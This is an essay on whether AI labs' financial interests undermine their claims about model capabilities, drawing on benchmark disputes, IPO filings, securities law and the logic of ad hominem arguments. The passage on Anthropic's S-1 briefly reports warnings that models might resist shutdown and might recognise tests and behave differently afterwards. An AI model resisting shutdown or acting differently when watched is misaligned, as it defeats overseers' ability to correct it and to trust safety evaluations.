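# The profit motive and the credibility of AI capability claims

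## What do critics mean when they say AI capability claims are driven by money?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general AI systems. These AI labs regularly make capability claims, which are statements about what a system can do now or will be able to do by some date. They also sell access to their systems, and most raise money from investors, so their income depends partly on whether people believe the claims. Many critics respond with the profit-motive argument, which is that people should reject or discount a capability claim because the speaker gains financially if they believe it.

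On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. By the company's account, about 950 AI agents (copies of the model that plan and carry out tasks on their own) spent 21 hours searching a large database of DNA sequences. One flagged a repeating pattern next to the gene for an unusual enzyme, and Anthropic's scientists followed it up in the laboratory. Anthropic compared the system to CRISPR, the microbial machinery behind a Nobel-winning method of gene editing, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company suspected "a new gene editing mechanism". Anthropic was about to hold its IPO, its first sale of shares to the public. *Anthropic, Claude scopre un nuovo enzima*, an article on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, called the comparison an excellent way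 to attract scientists and investors while nobody yet knew what the enzyme system did.

Biologists also raised objections that were unrelated to money and would apply equally to a university's press release. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, found the results interesting but said they did not demonstrate gene editing. Salon's *AI hype promises miracles. That's as risky as doomsday talk* (2026) quotes Dimitri Perrin of the Queensland University of Technology, who saw a resemblance to CRISPR in the system's architecture but no evidence that it functions like CRISPR.

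The announcement made several claims, some bolder than others. The most modest was that the enzyme system exists, and Punto Informatico accepted the laboratory confirmation of it. The CRISPR comparison went further, and Amodei's suggestion that the finding could be a step towards cures for most diseases within five to ten years went further still. Anthropic stood to gain if people believed any of these claims, but its evidence covered only the first. Punto Informatico sees the share sale as the reason the company made the CRISPR comparison so early. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru was harsher. Salon quotes her calling the people behind such publicity "scammers" and accusing the media of "press-release-as-a-service". Investors reacted before peer review, and Scripps News noted that shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement.

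### How labs report what a model can do

Most disputes of this kind concern scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. One benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, places a system in unfamiliar puzzle environments and measures how efficiently it learns to solve them. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, the headline score on this benchmark was 99.9%. The model achieved it with a specialised harness, the "Provider Adapter". A harness is the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools and memory during a test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral Standard harness. Neither score is false, but each describes the model together with its harness, so readers who see only one score will form rather different pictures of the model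 depending on which one they see.

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, ran its own tests of Astra. This was an independent evaluation, meaning one run by someone other than the system's developer. Labs also publish a system card with a new model. This document reports the lab's own tests of the model's capability and safety, and the lab decides what goes into it.

### Four kinds of capability claim

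A score like the one on ARC-AGI-3 is a measured result. An outsider with access to the model and the test can repeat the measurement, and a lab that invented the number would be at serious risk of getting caught.

Forecasts can't be checked this way until their date arrives. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at almost any intellectual task, would arrive within a couple of years, R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports. Amodei said in a promotional video that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental disorders would be things of the past in under a decade. According to Alto Adige's *Ricercatori scettici sugli ambiziosi programmi scientifici di Anthropic*, AI's potential to speed up drug discovery was central to Anthropic's presentation to investors, who had to decide whether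 to buy shares years before anyone could check the prediction. But people also make over-optimistic forecasts when they have no shares to sell. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer and university researcher with no AI company to take public, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

Internal figures are numbers that a lab produces from its own tests or records and that outsiders cannot reproduce. OpenAI put Astra's hallucination rate, roughly how often the model states something false as fact, at 4.2%, down from 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Live Science reports that OpenAI changed the published figure to 2.0% after the launch and then changed it back. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran its own test and found a fall from 92% to 51%. Both sets of figures show an improvement, but their levels differ so much that they must measure different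 things, and readers cannot reconcile them without seeing OpenAI's test.

Warnings of danger are also capability claims, because a system can only do serious harm if it is able to. When Anthropic said in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, it was also telling the public how good Mythos was at finding software flaws. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* and The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* (2026) treat such warnings as a sales pitch, as does the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng in remarks reported by NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026).

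Some statements move from a specific test result to a broader claim. At the Astra launch, Brockman cited the ARC-AGI-3 score and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, objected that the publicity moved too quickly from particular tests to a new era, and that AGI has no stable definition to measure a system against. Her comments appear in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), which also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

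Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered neither evidence nor definitions, and called the announcement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat" (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). Such a statement is hard to call false because nobody has said what would make it true. Marcus objects that Huang presented it with the authority of a measurement when it wasn't one.

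### Three versions of the argument

Critics who bring up money can mean different things by it, often within one article. Some criticize only the business, not the technology's capabilities. Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the industry's finances, argues that the business model of generative AI does not work, and IBTimes UK's *'GenAI Doesn't Work'* observes that he focused on costs and revenue rather than on whether the technology is impressive. The profit-motive argument instead uses a speaker's finances to cast doubt on what the speaker says about the technology. It has three versions, called here the falsity, discount and selection versions.

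The falsity version holds that the claim is false because the speaker profits from it. Hardly anyone says this outright. Jeffrey Funk, a writer on technology bubbles, comes close in Mind Matters' *AI and the extraordinary claims made without extraordinary evidence*, where he finds it unsurprising that "hype and fraud" should increase just before loss-making labs sell shares. Marcus invited a similar inference in June 2025, after Altman wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. Marcus wrote that Altman kept making bigger promises, and asked whether Elizabeth Holmes had done the same. Holmes founded Theranos, a blood-testing company once worth $9 billion, which collapsed after investigators found that its leaders had deceived investors about what its technology could do. Futurism's *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic* reports Altman's reply that OpenAI had hundreds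 of millions of happy users and that Marcus might be a troll. Those users are decent evidence that ChatGPT is useful, and Theranos had nothing comparable, but they are much weaker evidence for the disputed claim that superintelligence is close.

The strongest form of the falsity version needs more than a motive. Suppose a company is losing money and needs new capital, investors will supply it only if they believe one particular claim, and nobody outside the company can test that claim before they pay. The company then has reason to make the claim whether or not it is true. If claims that large usually turn out to be wrong, this one is probably wrong too. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) makes the financial half of this argument. It says the industry's share prices and the repayment of investors in its data centres depend on the claim that large language models (the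 technology behind ChatGPT and Claude) will reach superintelligence by roughly 2028. The link between funding and capability can even be contractual. According to iDNES.cz's *Investoři zpochybňují ocenění OpenAI. Podle nich na oznámených 852 miliard dolarů nedosahuje*, $35 billion of Amazon's investment in OpenAI was conditional on the lab either going public or reaching AGI.

But the American Affairs essay argues that the claim is false because structural problems in the software rule out superintelligence in the medium term, not because so much money depends on it. Marcus argues similarly. In a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, he called the belief that AGI is near "literally a trillion dollar bet", then argued on technical grounds that the bet is a bad one, because language models are flawed imitators and the gains from making them larger have begun to fade. Both critics rely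 on the technical argument to show that the claim is wrong, and use the money to explain why people would keep making it anyway.

The more modest discount version holds that the speaker's interest is a reason to believe a claim less than if a disinterested person had made it, though the claim may still be true. The Los Angeles Times column *How the coming AI-related IPOs could puncture the AI bubble* makes this case by citing the investor Benjamin Graham, who warned in 1949 that new share issues come with special salesmanship and so call for "a special degree of sales resistance". The column argues that insiders sell at a moment that suits them, with a publicity campaign behind the sale. Some critics apply the same reasoning to model launches. A lab releases a model after spending billions of dollars on it and often before trying to raise billions more, so these critics read the launch documents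 as they would read an advertisement. An advertisement may be mostly accurate, but a sensible buyer does not expect it to emphasize the product's faults.

Marcus's reaction to Astra shows how a critic discounts such claims in practice, and it is much milder than his comparison with Theranos. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called the model "pretty impressive" and noted multiple reports that it was a genuine advance. He added that enthusiasts had received an early look and sceptics had not, which he considered sound marketing but often misleading, and he expected the excitement to cool. If a lab picks the first reviewers for their enthusiasm, their praise is weaker evidence than the same praise from reviewers picked at random, even if they are all sincere. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* similarly discounts a post about AGI by Nvidia's chief,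 which also promoted the company's chips, but allows that Astra might live up to the claims. Neither Marcus nor the columnist specifies how much to discount such claims.

The selection version holds that, even if nobody says anything false, commercial pressure shapes which true things labs measure and publicise. Its best-known advocate is Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. When Politico asked her in December 2023 which technology was most overhyped, she declined to pick one and said that the venture capital business model "needs to be understood as requiring hype". Jacobin's *Don't Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) opens with this answer. In an interview at *The Futurist Summit*, she similarly said that established technology companies are driven by a requirement to report growth every quarter, forever.

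Venture funding might favor founders who make big claims, whether or not any of them is lying. Investors pay now for returns that are years away, so they value a young company largely on the future it describes. Founders who describe a bigger future would then raise more money, hire more people and get more attention, while cautious founders would raise less and drop out of view. After a few rounds of this, the public would mostly hear from the founders with the biggest stories.

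The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, extends this criticism to how AI performance is measured. Its *Artificial Power* argues that the field generally uses the scale of computing power and data as a stand-in for performance, which suits the few companies that control most of both. The measure does favour those companies, but it could still be accurate. The institute itself says that from around 2012 it became apparent that larger scale could bring substantial gains in performance.

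Selection can also happen in how companies describe what their models can do. Amsterdam Alternative's *AI's story and the money that it makes* grants that the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI have "unprecedented capacities" and that the cybersecurity community is right to be alarmed. It objects to the story the companies build on those abilities, of machines with intentions and a dubious morality, because in its view that story raises the companies' market value. People with nothing to sell will then repeat such stories. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* gives the example of Senator Bernie Sanders, a longstanding opponent of Wall Street. His report warned that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years, a number his staff had obtained by asking ChatGPT to analyse job descriptions.

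Selecting a favorable test score can be as simple as running the test many times. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attributed the shifting figures around Astra's launch to "benchmaxxing", the practice of repeating an evaluation with slightly different prompts, harnesses or amounts of computing power in search of the highest score. Each score is genuine, but the published one reflects the model's best run rather than its typical performance.

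An outsider who reruns a published benchmark learns nothing about the results a lab left out. Evidence for the selection version has to come from elsewhere, such as a test the lab used to report and then dropped, or an outsider's score on a test the lab skipped. Astra's launch offers some of both. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and in September 2025 the company published GDPval, a benchmark of such work across 44 occupations. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) found no GDPval score in either the launch announcement or the system card, although OpenAI published many other results that day. The newsletter concedes that the omission disproves nothing about AGI, and OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for it. However, Artificial Analysis tested Astra on GDPval-AA v2, its own benchmark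 of workplace tasks across 44 occupations, and Live Science reports that the model ranked significantly lower than its predecessor had.

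## What do AI labs gain from being believed, and what do they risk by overstating?

Anthropic's IPO shows how much money an AI lab can raise when investors believe in its technology. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, which The Tech Portal calls the largest IPO on record. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. At the IPO price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that staff and investors have a right to receive later. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts its revenue for the twelve months to September at $35 billion. Investors were therefore paying more than 40 times a year's sales, which makes sense only if they expect sales to grow many times over.

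That growth depends on what the models can do. Anthropic told prospective investors that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). An investor who believes next year's Claude will do far more office work will also expect Anthropic to earn far more.

A small change in investors' beliefs can be worth a lot of money to an AI lab. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors think Anthropic will be worth $3 trillion if its models take over a large share of office work and $500 billion if they don't. If investors put the chance of success at 40%, the company's expected value is $1.5 trillion. An announcement that raises their estimate to 41% adds $25 billion to that value before the company sells any more subscriptions.

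Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10% of the company, so in this example they would gain $2.5 billion. Their actual stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the IPO price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and the listing also made thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic and sell it computing power. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Some of the money Anthropic spends on chips and data centres goes to its own shareholders, so those who supply it have reason to want people to believe in Claude for the sake of both their shares and their sales.

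The founders agreed not to sell their shares for up to a year, while other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. A claim that fooled investors for only a few weeks would therefore earn the founders little, although the company would keep the $81.3 billion. The founders also control 50.1% of the vote, so outside shareholders can't remove them if the share price falls. This protects them from some of the pressure for constant growth that Whittaker describes, but they still have a very large financial interest in the share price.

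### Paying for computing power

Anthropic needs money mainly for computing power. By November 2026 it had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, The Tech Portal reports. Its agreement with Amazon is for at least $110 billion by April 2036, and its agreements with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could reach $120.5 billion by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the public and private share sales brought in $107.3 billion. Even if it spent all of this on its commitments, it would still need more than $650 billion from customers, lenders or new shareholders, so it needs them to keep believing in Claude for years.

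The same contracts make it dangerous for Anthropic to believe its own exaggerations. It must pay for much of the computing power "regardless of actual usage", so it will still owe the money if its models disappoint and customers leave. Its managers therefore need accurate private forecasts, whatever they say in public. Customers who use Claude every day also notice when it falls behind. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because its models were weaker than its rivals'. Overstating what a current model can do is a poor way to keep these customers, although they can't yet test predictions about 2030.

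The argument that the profit motive leads AI labs to make false capability claims is strongest for a company that is losing money and must raise new capital. Anthropic did not fit that description well in late 2026. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, and it had not yet spent most of the money it had raised. Its reported net loss of $104 billion over nine months mainly reflects an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, which grew as the company became more valuable.

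Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding shares given to staff. In early November it closed the first $11 billion of a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion. According to a source who spoke to Reuters, cited by The Paypers, OpenAI told investors that growth had sped up after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, and that its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026. If the source is right, OpenAI used the reception of a new model directly as an argument for funding, two months after Brockman had spoken of an AGI era.

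But OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation was lower than it had sought. It had set out to raise $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, while *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) puts the valuation it first sought at $1.5 trillion. Prospective buyers of Anthropic shares also lowered their estimates, from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion a month later. Neither lab's models had become worse in that month, but investors had seen more of Anthropic's finances, technology shares had fallen sharply, and the US midterm elections had raised the prospect of limits on new data centres. Capability claims are only one influence on these valuations, and in the autumn of 2026 other influences outweighed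 them.

### Reasons to play a system down

Labs can also lose money by making their models sound too capable. In November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or releasing new models until safety measures catch up. Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* reports that the complaint cites the companies' statements that AI could cause catastrophic harm. If a model later does serious damage, the company's earlier warning can help victims argue that it knew what might happen. Insurance may not cover the damages. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

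Even calling for caution can get AI labs sued. In September Amodei proposed that the labs slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Within a week, paying subscribers sued their four companies, arguing that a pact to slow progress breaks competition law and makes subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

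Labs also have a political reason for restraint. Anthropic's list of risks for investors includes special taxes on AI, organised opposition to data centres and "sweeping regulatory responses" to an accident at any lab. A chief executive who predicts mass unemployment makes it easier to argue for such taxes, and some lab leaders softened their predictions about jobs before the planned share sales.

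A lab's financial interest depends on the particular claim. Saying that a model is excellent at writing software helps to sell it. Saying that it will put millions of programmers out of work may impress some investors but also alarms voters, and saying that it might escape human control adds legal risk. A critic who says that a lab would profit from a claim has to weigh these drawbacks against the gains.

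For several years, a contract gave OpenAI a reason to declare that it had achieved AGI and Microsoft a reason to deny it. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to sell its technology, but those rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through its later versions. Under a 2023 agreement, AGI reportedly meant systems able to earn early investors the maximum profits they were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The companies could have applied that definition using financial figures alone, without testing the systems. In October 2025 they handed the decision to an independent panel of experts, and OpenAI announced that it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

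Microsoft and OpenAI dropped this arrangement on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) said that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Critics therefore can't explain Brockman's talk of an AGI era the following September as an attempt to escape from Microsoft.

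Amazon's conditional $35 billion gives OpenAI a direct reason to say that it has reached AGI, because reaching AGI is one way to collect the money. The $35 billion is most of the $50 billion that Amazon promised in March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. But OpenAI could also collect it by selling shares to the public, which it expects to do as early as 2027.

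### What the law punishes

US law treats a company's statements differently depending on where it makes them. Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue if this document misstated a material fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

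Buyers who sue under Section 11 don't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them. Once they show that a statement was false and material, the company has almost no defence, though its directors and banks can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care. Damages cannot exceed the offer price. If a false statement in Anthropic's S-1 made its shares fall to $50, someone who had paid $83 could claim $33 a share. Anthropic would owe less if it could prove that something else had caused part of the fall.

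Claims in interviews, blog posts and private presentations come under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud in buying and selling shares. *Was the AI in the Code, or Just in the Valuation?* (Nisli, 2026) explains that the rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, so OpenAI had to obey it while raising its latest round. But investors who sue under it must point to specific facts showing that a statement was false and that executives meant to mislead. Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a court threw out fraud claims against the software company C3.ai but let a narrow claim about its IPO documents continue.

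Courts also excuse "puffery", meaning praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Mondaq's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* describes a failed lawsuit against a software company whose executives had said they felt good about its ability to compete. The court held that such remarks were too general to give investors any particular impression of the company's AI. A bold, undefined claim can therefore be legally safer than a modest, exact one. An investor can show that an invented benchmark score is false, but would find it much harder to show that the "AGI era" has not begun.

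Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a listed company can usually defend itself against investors' lawsuits over a forecast if it attached meaningful warnings. The Act excludes IPOs from this protection, although a judge may still excuse a forecast in a prospectus because of the warnings around it, under an older rule that courts developed. Anthropic therefore had more reason to be careful about predictions in its S-1 than it will have in its quarterly reports.

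The SEC's "gun-jumping" rules also restrict what a company preparing an IPO can say outside its S-1, though the agency's chairman, Paul Atkins, said in May 2026 that he would welcome changes to the rules, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). After Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had given the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1, it still released new models and publicised the enzyme discovery before the listing.

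### The "AI washing" cases

Regulators have punished several companies for "AI washing", or exaggerating how much AI a business uses or what that AI can do. The SEC brought two of the first cases in March 2024, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed that its AI could predict which companies were "about to make it big", and Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The SEC found the claims false or misleading, and the firms settled for $225,000 and $175,000, according to SC Media's *What is ‘AI washing?’*. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold voice-ordering software to drive-through restaurants. The SEC found that human workers had to help with the vast majority of orders, but it imposed no fine.

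Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, raised over $42 million after telling investors that the app completed between 93% and 97% of purchases automatically. The SEC alleges that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere handled most of the orders, and that engineers secretly processed orders by hand during demonstrations for investors. Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'* cites earlier reporting that people had handled between 60% and 100% of transactions in 2021. The SEC and federal prosecutors charged Saniger in April 2025, two years after Nate dissolved. That month they also charged Ramil Palafox, who had raised about $198 million for an AI trading platform that did not exist. A court sentenced Palafox to 20 years in prison in February 2026.

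The SEC brought no cases about AI claims in the first half of 2026, but announced three in August and September. Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) describes them. GenesisAI had claimed a waiting list of customers for its online market in AI models, and the SEC alleged that the list did not exist. Its former chief executive settled, agreeing to pay a $50,000 penalty and give up another $50,000. The other two cases, against Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro, concern trading systems that the SEC says were made up.

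None of these companies was an AI lab, and most of the claims were crudely false, because the AI was missing or people were doing its work. Investors have had more trouble in court when a company has real technology but exaggerates it. In August 2026 a New York judge dismissed claims that TELUS International had exaggerated its AI capabilities, reasoning that the company had such capabilities and that the investors had not identified a specific false claim about a product. The case against Evolv Technologies is closer to what critics accuse the labs of. Evolv sells a real AI system for detecting weapons, and investors alleged that it had overstated how well the system worked and had misrecorded revenue. In April 2026 it asked a court to approve a $15 million settlement.

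The lack of such cases against the labs is therefore weak evidence that their claims are accurate. Shareholder lawsuits usually follow a fall in a listed company's share price, and no leading lab had sold its own shares on a stock exchange until November 2026. The SEC is also focused on other matters. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures (CNA, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). The law firm Gesmer Updegrove expects future cases to concern spending, revenue and financing rather than whether a company uses AI (*SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures*, 2026).

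### What Anthropic told investors in its S-1

Anthropic published its S-1 in late October 2026. It contains some confident claims, including that Claude has had "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". The founders wrote in a letter to shareholders that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself". Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as a bet on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better ones. Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

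International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic also warned that its revenue would not continue to grow at comparable rates. Nobody could have expected otherwise, so the admission was less damaging to the share sale than it might seem. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from about $1.2 billion a year earlier. Two more years of growth at that rate would bring Anthropic about $3 trillion in the first half of 2028 alone.

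Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI lab, used 38 pages for them in its own filing. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist being shut down. It also told investors that a model may realise when it is being tested, which limits how well the company can judge its safety. The same limit applies to Anthropic's own safety reports, because a model that behaves well during a test may behave differently afterwards.

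Lawyers have good reasons to write long lists of this kind. The SEC requires companies to disclose the main risks to investors, and Section 11 makes them liable for leaving out important facts. Shareholders who lose money will find it harder to claim that Anthropic hid a danger if it described that danger before they bought. Most of the warnings are about what "may" or "could" happen, so they are difficult to prove false. The SEC's staff also question companies about their drafts and can prompt them to say more. Asianet Newsable's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Says SEC Staff Is Reviewing Anthropic’s ‘Unusual’ AI* reports that Atkins nevertheless called Anthropic's warning about humanity an unusual disclosure that he had not seen before. Legal caution explains why Anthropic would mention the danger at all, but investors can't infer from it how likely the company thinks the danger is.

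Much of the press found the S-1 alarming, but Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He observed that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats making AI systems behave as intended mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. In his view, the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. He thinks it also plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The September version of the prospectus did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research, though the company had said separately that such work used about 6% of its AI research computing power in a sample week in July.

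Both reactions are reasonable because they rest on different comparisons. Anthropic's warnings are extreme compared with those of other companies going public, but milder than what its own people say elsewhere. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In the S-1, Anthropic tied the danger particularly to systems that people misuse, copy, turn into weapons or allow to act with a high degree of autonomy. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic softened its account of AI's dangers in the document it used to sell shares, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it talks about catastrophe mainly to impress investors.

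## Is it a fallacy to answer a claim by pointing to the speaker's profit?

Pointing to the speaker's profit is a fallacy if the critic treats it as proof that the claim is false or uses it to dismiss evidence that anyone can check, but it is a fair reply if the speaker is asking people to take the claim on trust. Most capability claims rest partly on evidence and partly on trust, so a critic has to work out which parts depend on the company's word.

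An ad hominem argument targets a person rather than what the person said. The profit-motive argument resembles the "circumstantial" kind. According to *Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy* (2006), textbooks use this label when a critic alleges that an opponent's position comes from self-interest or dogmatic bias. Unlike calling Sam Altman a fraud, which would be plain abuse, saying that he talks about AGI because OpenAI needs investors would be circumstantial.

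Wikipedia's *Ad hominem* classifies ad hominem attacks as a type of genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its source instead of the evidence for it. Someone who rejects a benchmark score only because it first appeared in a press release makes this mistake, since an independent tester might have found the same score.

In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis invented his own name for the habit, "Bulverism", after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver. In the story, which Worldview Bulletin quotes, the five-year-old Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The boy concludes that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume his opponents are wrong and then explain why they made the mistake.

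Lewis objected mainly to people explaining why a man is wrong before they have shown that he is. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reproduces, he says that the only way to find out whether a sum is right is to work through it, and that a critic may look for psychological causes only after showing that the man is wrong. The American Affairs essay on the AI bubble roughly follows this rule, because its case against imminent superintelligence is technical.

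Lewis also thought that Bulverists exempt themselves from their own argument. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes his remark that they try to show that the other man "has causes and not reasons", while claiming to have reasons themselves. OpenAI's need for capital may well have shaped what Altman believes about AGI, and a newsletter writer's need for subscribers may have shaped what he believes about Altman, but we can't judge how close AGI is from either influence.

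### When an appeal to bias is fair

Lewis's advice works well for people who can see the sum. The philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote extensively about fallacies, also considered cases where listeners depend on the speaker, and concluded that an appeal to bias is often reasonable.

Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, imagine Bob and Wilma discussing acid rain. Wilma argues that reports have greatly exaggerated the problem and that fixing it would cost too much. Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think this is a useful contribution, particularly if Wilma hadn't disclosed her board seat, but it doesn't refute her argument. She could reply that an independent agency had investigated and reached the same conclusion, and Bob would then have to deal with the investigation. If he refused to listen on the grounds that nobody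 from a coal company can ever be trusted, he would be "poisoning the well", which Krabbe and Walton always count as a fallacy in a serious discussion.

They also notice that Bob could criticize Wilma whichever side she took. If she had called acid rain a serious problem, he could have called her a hypocrite for working in the coal industry. Similarly, when an AI lab says its model is dangerous, critics can call the warning an advertisement, and when it says the model is safe, they can say it is protecting its sales. If a critic would have objected to either statement, the objection is not evidence about the model.

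Walton suggested testing an allegation of bias by asking whether the setting requires the speaker to consider both sides, and what evidence there is that the speaker has failed to do so. Readers don't expect an advertisement to be balanced, but a system card is supposed to report a lab's tests, so critics can fairly complain if it leaves out the bad results. An executive's shares give him a motive to leave them out, but critics need further evidence to show that he did.

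Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, asks whether the speaker's argument depends on the speaker's credibility. He also asks whether the critic is only questioning that credibility or is claiming that the speaker's conclusion is false. He wrote these questions for accusations of hypocrisy, such as a child's reply to a parent who smokes but tells the child not to. The child can reasonably doubt the parent's sincerity, but the parent's behavior doesn't weaken the medical evidence against smoking.

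The same questions apply to accusations of bias. A speaker's profit motive can be a reason to doubt their credibility, but it cannot show that their claim is false. It is a reasonable ground for giving the claim less weight if the claim depends on the speaker's credibility, but offers little reason to do so otherwise.

### Argument and testimony

Listeners can check the reasons in an argument for themselves, whoever the speaker is. But when a speaker offers testimony, which asks them to believe something because the speaker says so, they need to know whether the speaker is honest and in a position to know.

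In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines that you are resting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have no reason to doubt the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The speaker may be honest but can't see the traffic. Employees of AI labs can see an unreleased system better than anyone outside, but their honesty is open to doubt because the company that sells the system pays their wages.

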